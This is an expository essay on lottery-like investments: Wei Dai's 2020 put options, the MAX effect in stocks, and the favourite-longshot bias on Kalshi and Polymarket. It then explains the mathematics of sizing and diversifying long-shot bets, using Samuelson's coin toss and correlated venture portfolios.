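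Puts may be worth buying even at an unfavourable price for someone who owns a lot of stocks. Ilmanen's article, in a passage quoted by Quantpedia, acknowledges that they can be useful in a portfolio because their rare gains tend to come when investors value those gains most. This argument for insurance doesn't apply to a penny stock.

### Wei Dai's puts

On 10 February 2020, Wei Dai, an early participant in Bitcoin discussions, staked about 10 percent of his investments on put options because he thought investors were underestimating the new coronavirus. The options would pay off if the S&P 500 index of large US companies, then around 3,350, was below 3,000 on 17 April. He recorded the results on LessWrong in an *Open & Welcome Thread* (2020).

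The market kept rising at first, and the puts lost 40 percent. When it fell, they were up 125 percent, then 700, then 1,000. He also held puts with a lower strike, which did even better. At the highest point he reported, the two positions were worth 27 and 53 times what they had cost. He sold some and exchanged many of the others for puts with later expiry dates, which became almost worthless when the market recovered. He ended with about ten times his stake, having lost about 80 percent of the paper profit.

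Wei Dai attributed much of the gain to luck. He hadn't foreseen an oil dispute between Russia and Saudi Arabia or the failures in American virus testing, and he hadn't known that options were unusually cheap. A commenter on *my stumble on covid 19* noted that the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options, stayed flat until 20 February. When it jumped, the puts gained from the rise in volatility as well as from the falling market. According to the summary of his article in The 7 Circles' *Expected Returns 4*, Ilmanen expects insurance to be most overpriced just after a disaster, when people remember it vividly. The cheap options of early 2020 fit the other half of that pattern, in which insurance is less overpriced when no disaster is fresh in people's minds.

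Two other investors made similar bets and lost their entire stakes. Schiff Sovereign's *How I lost 100% of my investment on the Corona Virus* also describes buying out-of-the-money puts on the S&P 500, which the writer expected to make about ten times the stake. The puts expired on Friday 21 February, and the market plunged the following Monday. In *Financial lesson from 2020* (2021), a finance teacher describes buying puts in April 2020, expecting a second crash. The market kept rising and the puts expired worthless. An option buyer has to be right about both direction and timing, and has to buy before the price reflects the expected move.

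### Deciding when to sell

The asymmetry that made the puts attractive in February did not show when to sell them in March. When Wei Dai bought them, the most he could lose was the tenth of his investments he had staked. He later recalled that they peaked at 30 to 50 times their cost. If he had sold none, they would have made up more than three-quarters of his wealth at that point. His possible loss had grown from the original stake to everything the puts could be sold for.

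He underestimated how fast the US government and central bank would act to support the market. A commenter with some experience trading options advised planning the exit before buying, for both a loss and a win. The commenter also warned that implied volatility rarely stays high for long after a crash, so puts can lose value even before the market recovers.

A rule for selling can prevent the worst regrets, but it also reduces the largest gains. Suppose a trader sells half of an option position every time the price doubles. The first sale recovers the stake, and each later sale brings in the same sum again. If the option rises to 32 times its original price, the trader has made five sales and has six times the stake, including the value of the options still held. Someone who sold nothing would have 32 times the stake. Selling early makes a good result more likely, but it gives up much of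 the rare, enormous gain that the argument for buying relied on.

An investor who gets out of the market at a good time may still have to decide when to buy back in. In a comment on *The EMH is False* (2021), a LessWrong post about beating the market, Gwern described someone who had sold all their stocks around February 2020. More than a year later they still hadn't bought back in, and had missed a return of about 20 percent in 2020.

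### What one win says about the market

When the puts were worth eight times their cost, Wei Dai reasoned that the market had given events this bad less than a 1 in 8 chance. This is the break-even probability at net odds of 7. If a put's price is fair, its chance of ever reaching eight times that price can't be more than 1 in 8. Otherwise a trader could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that point. For the tenfold return he finally kept, the limit is 1 in 10. He called the trade the final nail in the coffin of the efficient-market hypothesis, "at least for me".

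Meadows praised the trade but thought it provided very little evidence about market efficiency. Someone comes out ahead on every trade, and people constantly predict crashes, so some will be right, just as about one person in 32,800 would call 15 coin tosses correctly. Meadows wanted to see a long record of risk-adjusted returns compared with a suitable benchmark. Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew* similarly called investors in mid-February "wrong, but rationally wrong", because researchers predict dozens of events every year that never occur or barely affect investments.

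Wei Dai agreed that outsiders should discount his result, because they hear about winners more than losers. He could give it more weight himself, because he knew that he hadn't made a string of failed bets beforehand. But even for him, the result is weaker evidence of skill than he suggests. Suppose he had first thought there was a 1 percent chance that he had the skill to beat the market, that this skill would have guaranteed a tenfold return, and that without it he had a 1 in 10 chance of the same return. The win should then have raised his estimate to about 9 percent.

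His later record is better evidence. In February 2026 he estimated that his investments had grown about ninefold in six years, while the S&P 500 had returned 127 percent. Excluding the doubling from the puts, his investments had grown about 4.5-fold. He acknowledged that luck was still hard to rule out without an analysis of the risks he had taken.

### Steady gains and a hidden loss

Some trades have the opposite payoff, with frequent small gains and rare large losses. Early Retirement Now's *we are so skewed* (2017) describes selling options and making money on 94 percent of trades. Neither that success rate nor a long shot's large prize is enough to show that a bet is profitable on average. Someone who wins 94 percent of the time will still lose money if the average loss is more than about 16 times the average gain.

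*The EMH is False* recommended trades that looked safer. One was to sell a token on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX that would pay $1 if Donald Trump was president on 1 February 2021. Weeks after he lost the election, the token still traded at 15 to 17 cents. Someone who sold it at 16 cents stood to gain 16 cents or lose 84. If Trump's real chance was 1 percent, the average profit was about 18 percent of the money at risk.

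The post's other main trade used perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. When the contracts traded above the coin's price, buyers had to pay sellers regularly. A trader could buy bitcoin, sell an equal amount of the contract so that price changes cancelled out, and collect the payments. The author, deluks917, expected a return of at least 5 percent over the next month, and said that even a 1 percent risk of losing the money on the exchange wouldn't change the conclusion.

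That arithmetic was correct. At a 5 percent monthly profit, the trade is favourable if the exchange's chance of failing each month is below about 4.8 percent. But nobody could infer the actual chance from the returns. A commenter pointed out that banks considered Lehman Brothers a safe trading partner in 2006. The author replied that exchanges had operated for years and that customers rarely lost their funds. However, an exchange with a 5 percent chance of failing each month has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 months.

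FTX failed 20 months after the post appeared. The election bet had paid out long before, and anyone who had withdrawn the proceeds kept them. The author didn't expect the high payments on perpetual futures to last. If they had, a trader who made 5 percent a month and withdrew it each time would have collected just enough to replace the original stake, which was stuck on the exchange. A trader who left the profits there would have seen the account grow to 2.7 times its starting value before losing access to all of it. Many customers recovered the dollar value of their accounts through the bankruptcy after waiting more than two years.

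Another commenter had suggested putting each trade in a separate FTX subaccount so that a loss on one wouldn't affect the others. This could limit the damage from a bad trade, but every subaccount still depended on the same exchange.

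## What lottery-like assets have paid their buyers

The average return on thousands of long shots is better evidence of their edge than any single outcome, because much of the luck cancels out. Researchers have measured these averages for stocks, options and prediction-market contracts, and found that buyers usually lost money or earned less than they would have on less lottery-like assets. The shortfall ranges from about one percentage point a month on some stocks to more than half the stake on the cheapest contracts, though a few groups of long shots show no clear shortfall.

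A stock can lag behind other stocks and still have a positive expected return, because stocks in general have risen over time. In prediction markets, however, traders win only what other traders lose, so if buyers of cheap contracts lose money on average, the traders on the other side make the same amount before fees.

### Lottery-like stocks

Kumar, who identified lottery-type stocks by their low price, high volatility and high skewness, also studied who bought them, using data on 62,387 customers who traded stocks through a large US discount broker between 1991 and 1996. Individual investors favoured lottery-type stocks, while institutions tended to avoid them. The heaviest buyers among the individuals resembled the heaviest players of state lotteries. They were more likely than other customers to be poor, young, single, male and living in a city, and to earn less than their neighbours.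 Kumar also found heavier buying among less educated investors and some ethnic minorities, but inferred both traits from the investor's postal code, so those findings partly reflect the investors' neighbourhoods.

Kumar estimated that, after adjusting for risk, lottery-type stocks cost the average investor 1.10 percent of the portfolio a year, or about $150 on the median portfolio of $13,869. Investors who kept at least a third of their money in these stocks lost more than 2.5 percent a year. A typical buyer would have earned 2.84 percent more by replacing the lottery-type stocks with more of the other stocks they already owned. Low-income investors lost the most relative to their income.

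Those results depend on which stocks the broker's customers picked and when they traded. Bali, Cakici and Whitelaw (2011), in *Maxing out*, avoided this problem by ranking every stock on the main US exchanges. At the end of each month they sorted the stocks into ten groups by MAX, the largest one-day gain that month, and recorded how each group did the next month. The 2008 working version used returns from July 1962 to December 2005.

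The seven groups with the smallest one-day gains each earned between 1.00 and 1.16 percent a month on average. The next two earned 0.86 and 0.52 percent, and the top group, whose stocks had jumped by an average of 24 percent in a single day, lost 0.02 percent. The top group trailed the bottom group by 1.03 percentage points a month, or roughly 12 a year. On average, people who bought the most lottery-like stocks roughly broke even and gave up almost everything they could have earned on other stocks.

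Ordinary compensation for risk can't explain the gap. Stocks in the top group were smaller, harder to trade and more sensitive to the market, and investors normally demand higher returns for all three. A stock in the top group had a 35 percent chance of being there again the next month, compared with 10 percent if jumps were random. Buyers seem to have been right to expect more big jumps, but to have paid too much for them.

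Another possibility is that prices overshoot on good news and then fall back, which could happen even if investors had no taste for lotteries. Bali and colleagues thought this unlikely, because stocks more often react too little to company news, but conceded it was hard to rule out. The result is also weaker when every stock counts equally instead of in proportion to its market value. The gap is then 0.65 points a month, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, although it is significant after an adjustment for risk.

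The result doesn't depend on very cheap shares. The top group's median share price was $6.47, and leaving out shares below $5 slightly widened the equal-weighted gap. But the sample didn't include the many penny stocks that trade over the counter, outside the main exchanges, so the result is little evidence about them.

Later researchers have looked for this MAX effect in Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere. *Trust and Lottery-Related Anomalies* tests whether the effect depends on how much people in a region trust strangers, using 8,875 US companies listed on Nasdaq between 1996 and 2018. The hypothesis is that trusting investors are less sceptical of exciting stories about a company's future. In regions where trust was relatively high, the top MAX group earned 1.34 percentage points a month less than the bottom group. In low-trust regions, the gap was 0.87 points and not statistically significant.

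That comparison alone is weak evidence that trust matters, since 0.87 points is still a large gap and the result may be insignificant only because the data are noisy. In a more convincing direct test of the difference, moving from a fairly low to a fairly high MAX lowered the next month's return by 0.18 points more in high-trust regions than in low-trust ones. However, trust is measured in the region where a company has its headquarters, and many of its shareholders live elsewhere.

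### What the owners think they are buying

*Why Do Investors Like Short-leg Securities?* (Chen, Hwang and Peng, 2025) examined the reasons given for buying stocks that earlier research had identified as expensive and likely to earn low returns. It drew on more than 1.7 million reports by professional analysts and 140,000 articles from the investment website Seeking Alpha. The analysts and writers mostly emphasized the chance of a huge gain, and put less weight on safety or the company's recent success.

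Chen and colleagues then surveyed people who owned such stocks. According to Nanyang Technological University's *Why Investors Chase “Lottery Stocks” That Consistently Underperform* (2025), 64 percent of institutional investors and 81 percent of private investors gave "upside potential" as their main reason for buying. Many called their holdings lottery-like opportunities, and some hoped they had found the next Amazon or Netflix.

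The survey shows that professionals can also be drawn to these stocks, and that many owners know what kind of bet they have made. It doesn't establish the conclusion in the university's summary, that the thrill of a possible large gain motivated these investors more than rational expectations did. Someone who had calculated that the upside was worth more than the price would also have named upside as the main reason.

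### Options

Far out-of-the-money options have a more extreme payoff than any of these stocks. LeCompte's *Returns for Leveraged Securities* summarizes research by Andrea Frazzini and Lasse Pedersen on assets with built-in leverage, whose prices move several percent when the underlying share or index moves 1 percent. Between 1996 and 2018, short-dated, out-of-the-money options returned less than similar options with less leverage. This fits Ilmanen's finding that buyers of index options had done poorly.

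Frazzini and Pedersen found the same pattern in funds designed to deliver twice an index's return. These funds aren't much like lottery tickets, so option buyers may be overpaying only partly for the small chance of an enormous gain, and partly for leverage, which lets them take a large position without borrowing.

The comparison leaves out trading costs, which take a larger share of the stake when the option is cheap. If dealers sell an option for 6 cents and buy it back for 5, a buyer who resells it at once loses 17 percent of the stake. On a $5 option, the same one-cent difference costs 0.2 percent.

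### The favourite-longshot bias

Prediction markets offer a cleaner test than stocks. A contract pays a dollar if it wins and nothing if it loses, so its price in dollars is the probability of winning at which a buyer breaks even. Researchers can therefore compare prices with how often contracts win.

Researchers found long ago that bets on unlikely winners in horse races return less on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found a strong version of it on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. They collected 313,972 prices for both sides of 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using the last price of each trading day for up to ten days before a market closed. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost over 60 percent of their money on average after fees, while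 those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

Kalshi's prices were still fairly good forecasts. If a 5-cent contract wins 3 percent of the time, the price is off by only two percentage points, but buyers lose 40 percent on average. Traders who take the other side at 95 cents win 97 percent of the time and make about 2 percent on average. Before fees, the dollar gains and losses cancel out, but the simple average of the two returns, which ignores the size of the stakes, is −19 percent. For the same reason, Bürgi and colleagues report an average return of about −20 percent across all contracts.

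On Kalshi, buyers lost less if they were patient. A "maker" posts an offer and waits, while a "taker" accepts an offer someone else has posted. Across all prices, makers lost about 10 percent on the average contract and takers lost 31 percent. Only takers paid fees during this period, and the fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, or 7 percent of the price. But makers also lost money on the cheapest contracts, so fees and impatience can't fully explain the losses. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the pattern only by assuming that traders overestimate small chances, at least slightly.

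### Three averages from the same trades

The largest study is Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts on Polymarket, another big prediction market, between November 2022 and March 2026. It counts purchases below 10 cents as long shots and purchases at 90 cents or more as favourites, and calculates what each would have returned, before fees, if the buyer had held it until the outcome was known.

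Polymarket groups related contracts into events. A presidential election, for example, is one event with a separate contract for each candidate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe could therefore weight either contracts or events equally when they averaged returns, and the average return on long shots depends on which is used.

| What counts equally | Return on long shots | 95% confidence interval | Return on favourites |
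|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

The average return can change sign depending on whether it is calculated per contract, per event or per dollar. Suppose, in a made-up example, that one popular event has eight contracts and buyers lose 20 percent on each. Two obscure events have one contract each, and buyers gain 20 percent on both. The average contract returns −12 percent, while the average event returns about +7 percent. If buyers put $900 of every $1,000 into the popular event, the average dollar returns −16 percent.

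Similarly, long shots on Polymarket tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts. Counting each event once, however many contracts it had, raised the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Long shots also had worse returns in the events that attracted the most money, so counting each dollar equally lowered the average by 23.4 points. How the money was divided among the contracts within an event made almost no difference.

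The dollar average shows what happened to the money people spent on long shots, but it is the least certain of the three. It covers more than 100 million purchases, but purchases of the same contract win or lose together, and a few heavily traded events can dominate the total. At an average price of only 1.17 cents, buyers as a group would have broken even if about one more token in every 430 had paid out.

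The 6.3 percent loss is more relevant to a buyer who put the same amount into every contract, and it is much better established than the 4.1 percent gain. The gain is not reliable enough to justify spreading money evenly over events instead.

 

The gain disappears if long shots include contracts priced up to 15 cents, and it becomes a statistically significant loss if the cutoff is 20 cents. The calculated gain also leaves out fees, and someone trying to put equal sums into thousands of obscure events might not find enough contracts for sale at the recorded prices.

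Results also differed by subject:

| Subject | Return, each contract equal | 95% interval | Return, each dollar equal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16% | −23% to −9% | −46% | −68% to −24% |
| Crypto | −15% | −18% to −12% | −13% | −20% to −5% |
| Finance | −3% | −11% to +6% | −72% | −93% to −51% |
| Culture | −26% | −36% to −17% | −19% | −43% to +6% |
| Tech | −21% | −36% to −6% | −19% | −42% to +4% |
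| Weather | −25% | −32% to −18% | +25% | +2% to +47% |
| Sports | +2% | −1% to +6% | +18% | −75% to +111% |

Only politics and crypto show a clear loss on both measures. Sports is the main exception, with positive returns on both, but neither return is clearly different from zero. Sports bettors on Polymarket may have avoided the usual loss on long shots, but there is no good evidence that they made a profit. The crypto contracts are bets about cryptocurrencies, so their returns don't measure what buyers of obscure coins have earned.

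Kalshi's buyers did much worse than Polymarket's, but part of the gap comes from different ways of measuring returns. The Kalshi figures include fees and use one price a day, while the Polymarket figures exclude fees and include every purchase. Fees were about 7 percent of the price, so they can explain only a small part of the gap.

### Why overpricing can last

Traders who think an asset is too expensive can't always push its price down by selling it. Economists call the obstacles limits to arbitrage.

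With stocks, the main obstacle is that a trader who doesn't own an overpriced share has to sell it short. That means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later to return it. Suppose a $5 stock has a 98 percent chance of falling to $3.50 and a 2 percent chance of rising to $50. It is worth $4.43 on average, so it is overpriced. Someone who sells $1,000 worth of it short has a 98 percent chance of making $300 and a 2 percent chance of losing $9,000, for an average profit of $114. A 12 percent borrowing fee would wipe out that average profit.

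The small chance of a huge gain that attracts buyers also makes short selling dangerous. Buying an underpriced stock doesn't carry this danger, and many investors who would readily buy one are unwilling or unable to sell short. Optimists can therefore influence the price of a lottery-like stock more easily than pessimists can.

Prediction markets remove this obstacle, because anyone who thinks a 5-cent contract is too expensive can bet against it for 95 cents and lose no more than that. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the bias has persisted anyway partly because the markets are small. Even in the busiest tenth of Kalshi's markets, total trading averaged only about $526,000 per contract, and the amount on offer at any moment was far smaller. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6 percent on average, but with a volatility of 33 percent. Spreading money over many contracts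 would reduce that risk, if a trader could find enough at good prices. Traders may also not have known about the bias.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tested whether the cost of tying up money deters people from selling long shots. For some events, Polymarket lets traders use the same dollar to back bets against several outcomes, since only one of them can happen. If tied-up money were the main obstacle, long shots in those events should have been less overpriced. Instead, their buyers lost 26 percent of their money, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. The events differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that sharing a dollar across bets made the overpricing worse, but it counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Heavy trading didn't remove the overpricing either. Long-shot buyers lost 29 percent in the most heavily traded quarter of the market and between 4 and 7 percent in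 the rest.

Steady demand also helps keep prices high. *Betting on Hope* (Carlson, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg analysis of over a billion transactions, which found that in about half of Kalshi's trading volume since the start of 2025, one side was seeking a return of at least 1,000 percent. Such a bet costs at most about 9 cents per dollar of payout. The other side was mostly sophisticated traders and market-making firms. By autumn 2026, these bets' share of volume had passed 65 percent as bettors took up parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all win.

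Parlays can compound a small disadvantage. If five unrelated bets each return 95 cents per dollar on average, and the price of the parlay is the product of their prices, the parlay returns 77 cents on average.

The bias may still shrink. On Kalshi it was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, and Whelan, in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, predicts that it will continue to decline. Publishing the results could help reduce it, because traders who learn of a profitable pattern tend to exploit it until it disappears.

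### Buyers who claim to know better

An average loss doesn't mean that every long shot is a bad bet. Some contracts in any group are underpriced, and a buyer who can pick them out will make money. The average does show how good the buyer's information has to be. If similar bets return *r* on average, with losses written as negative numbers, the chosen bet breaks even only if its chance of winning is

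1/(1 + *r*)

times the average for bets at that price. With Polymarket's 6.3 percent loss per contract, it has to be 7 percent more likely to win than the average contract. With the 19.3 percent loss per dollar, it has to be 24 percent more likely, and with Kalshi's 60 percent loss, two and a half times as likely. For stocks, someone who picks from Bali's top group starts about one percentage point a month behind someone who picks from the others.

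Some traders have better information. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a Kalshi market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet that Bezos wouldn't go. The price of a "yes" contract fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos didn't attend. Anyone who bought "yes" at 30 cents because it had become cheap was betting against people who had heard the family's plans.

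Bartlett and O'Hara analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found more informed trading in contracts about a single person or company than in contracts about broader subjects such as inflation or the stock market. Amateurs might also most easily feel like experts on the single-subject contracts. Makers, who post the offers that takers accept, lose money to informed traders on these contracts. They still earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract, more than twice what they earned on the broader ones, because takers consistently paid too much for "yes". Using special knowledge can also be illegitimate, and Kalshi has punished a political candidate for betting on his own race.

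It takes a long time to tell from a buyer's record on long shots whether the buyer has real knowledge. Suppose someone buys 100 unrelated contracts at 1 cent each, and each pays $1 if it wins. If the prices are fair and the buyer has no special knowledge, the chance of at least one win is 63 percent. If the buyer is skilled enough to pick only contracts that are twice as likely to win as their prices imply, the chance is 87 percent. One or two wins in 100 attempts are therefore weak evidence of skill.

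Early price rises are an even less reliable guide to final returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked one large set of long shots that buyers had acquired by posting offers. A day after purchase, the long shots were worth 6.6 percent more than they had cost, based on the latest trade prices, but if held to the end, they lost 36 percent.

Experience helped only a little. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked accounts by how long and how much they had traded, and found that even the most experienced fifth lost 21.6 percent on long shots. This group did 0.83 percentage points better than average on contracts bought in the same market, in the same week and at nearly the same price.

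## The portfolio argument: small positions and many bets

Investors who can't reliably pick the good long shots may still hope to control the risk by keeping a position so small that it hardly affects the rest of their money, or by buying many long shots and counting on a few to succeed. Both approaches are called diversification, but the math behind them differs, and neither can make an unfavourable bet profitable.

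### How much a favourable long shot deserves

Suppose an investor moves a fraction *w* of a portfolio from cash into a long shot whose result is unrelated to the other holdings. The long shot has an edge *e*, which is its expected return above that of cash, and its return has variance *v*. The move raises the portfolio's expected return by *w* × *e* and its variance by *w*² × *v*. Halving the position halves the expected gain but cuts the added variance to a quarter. If the edge is positive, the gain therefore outweighs the added risk when the position is small enough.

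Finding the best size requires a price for risk. The standard method, mean-variance analysis, subtracts a penalty of *A*/2 times the variance, where *A* measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk. The long shot then contributes

*we* − ½*Aw*²*v*,

which is largest when

*w* = *e*/(*Av*).

A bet's best portfolio weight is proportional to its edge divided by its variance. The earlier ticket, which costs $1 and has a 2 percent chance of paying $100, has an edge of 1 and a variance of 196. If *A* is 4, a moderate value, the ticket's best weight is 0.13 percent, or $128 of a $100,000 portfolio. The best weight for a stock fund that returns 5 percentage points more than cash, with a volatility of 15 percent, is 56 percent. The ticket's edge is 20 times as large as the fund's, but its weight is only about 1/435 as large.

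The benefit is small too. The $128 position has an expected profit of $128, and after the penalty for risk it is worth $64 to this investor.

A small position can account for much of a portfolio's risk. If the other holdings have a volatility of 15 percent, putting 0.1 percent of the money on the ticket raises the portfolio's volatility to 15.1 percent, but putting 1 percent on it raises it to 20.5 percent.

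The claim that any positive edge justifies some position also fails when the long shot tends to rise and fall with the rest of the portfolio. The added variance then includes a term proportional to *w*, so making the position smaller reduces that term no faster than it reduces the expected gain. If a speculative stock tends to move 1.5 percent when the market moves 1 percent, and the market returns 5 points more than cash, an investor who already holds the right amount of the market should want more than 7.5 points over cash from the stock before buying any. The US stocks with the largest recent one-day jumps roughly broke even on average, which is far less than that.

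### The Lotto Texas draw

Abrams and Garibaldi applied this method to the Lotto Texas drawing of 7 April 2007, whose tickets had an expected return of about 30 percent. They imagined someone with $1,000 to invest for a week in lottery tickets and five ordinary assets: a US bond fund, an index of foreign shares, an index of property companies, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq.

A single $1 ticket had a volatility of about $6,300. By Abrams and Garibaldi's formula, the best holding was at most 0.0003 cents' worth of tickets. They treated anything under 50 cents as zero, so the investor should buy none, even though the expected return was far more than any ordinary investment could earn in a week.

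A share in a syndicate is less risky than a single ticket because the same 50 cents is spread across many different tickets. Abrams and Garibaldi calculated that the syndicate would have to buy roughly 145,000 tickets before a 50-cent share might be worth holding. Because they used a rough upper limit on the best amount to hold, a share in a syndicate of that size might still not be worth buying. The syndicate would have about a 1 in 178 chance of winning the jackpot, and the investor's expected profit would be 15 cents.

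The calculation assumes that an investor cares only about expected return, variance and how the assets move together. Abrams and Garibaldi acknowledge objections to this assumption but use it because it is standard in finance. The assumption fits lottery tickets badly because nearly all of a ticket's variance comes from the chance of winning, which the method penalizes as if it were a risk of loss.

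Bernoulli's logarithmic utility doesn't have that flaw, and it gives much the same answer. On Abrams and Garibaldi's figures, someone with logarithmic utility would need to have more than $40 million before one whole ticket was worth its $1 price. A taste for skewness could change the answer, since someone who values a tiny chance of a fortune for its own sake might well buy a ticket. But that person might also have bought one in the Mega Millions drawing with an expected return of −26 percent, and their reason for buying has nothing to do with diversification.

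A big enough syndicate can remove most of the uncertainty by buying nearly every combination, which in Texas would have cost about $26 million. In 1992, syndicates won jackpots in Virginia, after buying about 70 percent of the combinations, and in Ireland, after buying about 92 percent. The lottery operators resisted paying, and both disputes ended in settlements.

### Buying a hundred tickets

Most buyers of long shots can't cover every outcome, but they can buy many separate bets. If tickets come from unrelated lotteries and each has a 2 percent chance of winning, the chance that *n* of them all lose is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 36 percent for 50 tickets and 13 percent for 100.

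But one win isn't always enough to make a profit. The table compares the 2 percent ticket with the half-percent ticket, which has the same price and prize but loses half the stake on average.

| Tickets bought at $1 each | All lose, 2% ticket | Overall profit, 2% ticket | Overall profit, half-percent ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 64% | 22% |
| 100 | 13% | 60% | 9% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 93% | 4% |
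| 1,000 | almost never | 99% | 1% |

The chance of a profit on the 2 percent tickets dips at 100 tickets because a single win then only returns the stake. Beyond that point, buying more tickets makes a profit more likely when the edge is positive and less likely when it is negative. Spreading money over a thousand overpriced contracts on a prediction market therefore makes a probable loss nearly certain.

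Start-up investors often argue for spreading money across many companies. AVC's *The Power Of Diversification* (2012), a post on a venture capitalist's blog, argues that an investor who backs one company will probably lose everything but might start to make money by backing ten. It assumes that 10 percent of start-ups return more than ten times the investment. Even if the outcomes are independent, a portfolio of ten has a 35 percent chance of including no such start-up.

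### Adding bets and splitting a stake

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss that paid $200 if they called it correctly and lost them $100 if they didn't. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He thought the law of averages would then make him almost sure to come out ahead.

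Samuelson's colleague was right about the odds, since a hundred tosses lose money only about once in 2,300 tries. But they also put more money at risk in total. Samuelson pointed out that his colleague could have had the same odds without risking more money by asking for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the size.

| Bet | Expected profit | Volatility | Largest loss | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
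| One toss, $200 against $100 | $50 | $150 | $100 | 50% |
| 100 tosses, $200 against $100 | $5,000 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 0.04% |
| 100 tosses, $2 against $1 | $50 | $15 | $100 | 0.04% |

Adding bets of the same size lowers the volatility per bet but raises the total volatility. Splitting one stake among many bets reduces the total volatility. Samuelson called it a fallacy to think that an insurer reduces its risk just by insuring more ships. Insuring twice as many ships also doubles the largest possible loss, and each of the insurer's owners is safer only if there are more owners to share the loss.

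Samuelson also proved that some people who refuse one toss must refuse a hundred. This applies to anyone who would turn down the toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to, from $10,000 poorer to $20,000 richer. Whatever happened in the first 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the last one, and so prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

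Samuelson noted that the proof doesn't cover people who would accept the toss if they were richer. Later economists described people who could refuse one bet and accept many without contradicting themselves. In *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Whelan (2024) argues that people don't behave this way if they become less averse to risk as they grow richer, which is the usual assumption. For small bets, Whelan proves that such people need more wealth to accept a longer series of bets than a shorter one.

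In one of Whelan's numerical examples, someone somewhat more cautious than Bernoulli's logarithmic investor needs $401 in wealth to accept Samuelson's toss and $1,103 to accept eleven of them, only $3 more than the $1,100 that eleven straight losses would cost. In this example, almost anyone who could cover that loss would take all eleven.

The real mistake Samuelson's colleague made may have been refusing the single toss. Under logarithmic utility, anyone with more than $200 in wealth should accept it. People who turn down a small favourable bet because they might lose would do better to consider whether the loss would matter.

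The same distinction applies to long shots. Putting $1 on each of a hundred tickets, each with a 2 percent chance of winning, leaves a 13 percent chance of losing the whole $100. If the stake is $100 per ticket, the chance of losing everything is still 13 percent, but the loss is $10,000. An investor who backs more start-ups with cheques of the same size is more diversified but also has more money at risk.

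### When the bets fail together

All these calculations assume that the bets are independent. If every pair has the same correlation *ρ* between its results, the variance of the average return on *n* bets is

*v*[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*].

As *n* grows, this falls towards *ρv* but never below it. With a correlation of just 0.02, an unlimited number of long shots has as much variance as 50 independent ones. A hundred obscure cryptocurrencies may therefore offer much less protection than a hundred lottery tickets, because a loss of confidence in the technology can lower all their prices at once.

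Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, modelled this for start-ups. Each company receives a hidden score, which depends partly on its own luck and partly on conditions it shares with others in the same industry, region or type of founder. It becomes a huge success if the score passes a threshold. The chance that a basket of 40 companies contains no such success depends on whether their scores are linked:

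| Each company's chance | No success, independent | No success, correlated | Equivalent number of independent bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.5% | 54.6% | 30 |
| 4% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 27 |
| 8% | 3.7% | 14.0% | 24 |
| 16% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 20 |

The last column gives the number of independent bets that would have the same chance of total failure. Correlation reduces this number more when each company is more likely to succeed. It also makes several successes at once more likely, so the average number of successes doesn't change. When each company has a 2 percent chance of success, correlation raises the chance of three or more successes from 4.6 to 8.3 percent.

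These results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size, because Sakamoto and colleagues took the average correlation of 0.12 between scores from research on bank loans and estimated the pattern of links from publicly traded shares. Spreading the companies across five industries helped only a little. When each company had a 4 percent chance of success and companies were linked only by industry, it cut the chance of no success from 32.4 to 29.2 percent. Adding links through region and founder type raised that chance back to 32.5 percent.

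Using the wrong success rate can distort a portfolio's estimated risk more than ignoring the correlation between bets. In *Beyond Picking Winners*, Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) studied 9,255 venture deals with known outcomes, of which about 9 percent had succeeded. They put the rate among all early-stage investments closer to 2 percent, because successful companies are more likely to end up in such datasets. With 40 independent bets, the chance that all of them fail is about 2 percent at a 9 percent success rate and nearly 45 percent at a 2 percent success rate.

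### When a few winners provide most of the return

A basket of $1 tickets that all pay $100 needs only a reasonable number of wins. Start-ups are harder to diversify because the size of a win varies enormously. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) proposes a formula that fits several large sets of venture returns. In it, the chance that an investment returns more than *x* times the stake is

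(0.35/*x*)^1.05.

About two-thirds of investments then lose money, and 3 percent return more than ten times the stake. The average return is $7.35 per dollar, but two-thirds of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 4,300 investments that return over 1,000 times the stake. A basket of 100 investments has a 2 percent chance of containing one of these.

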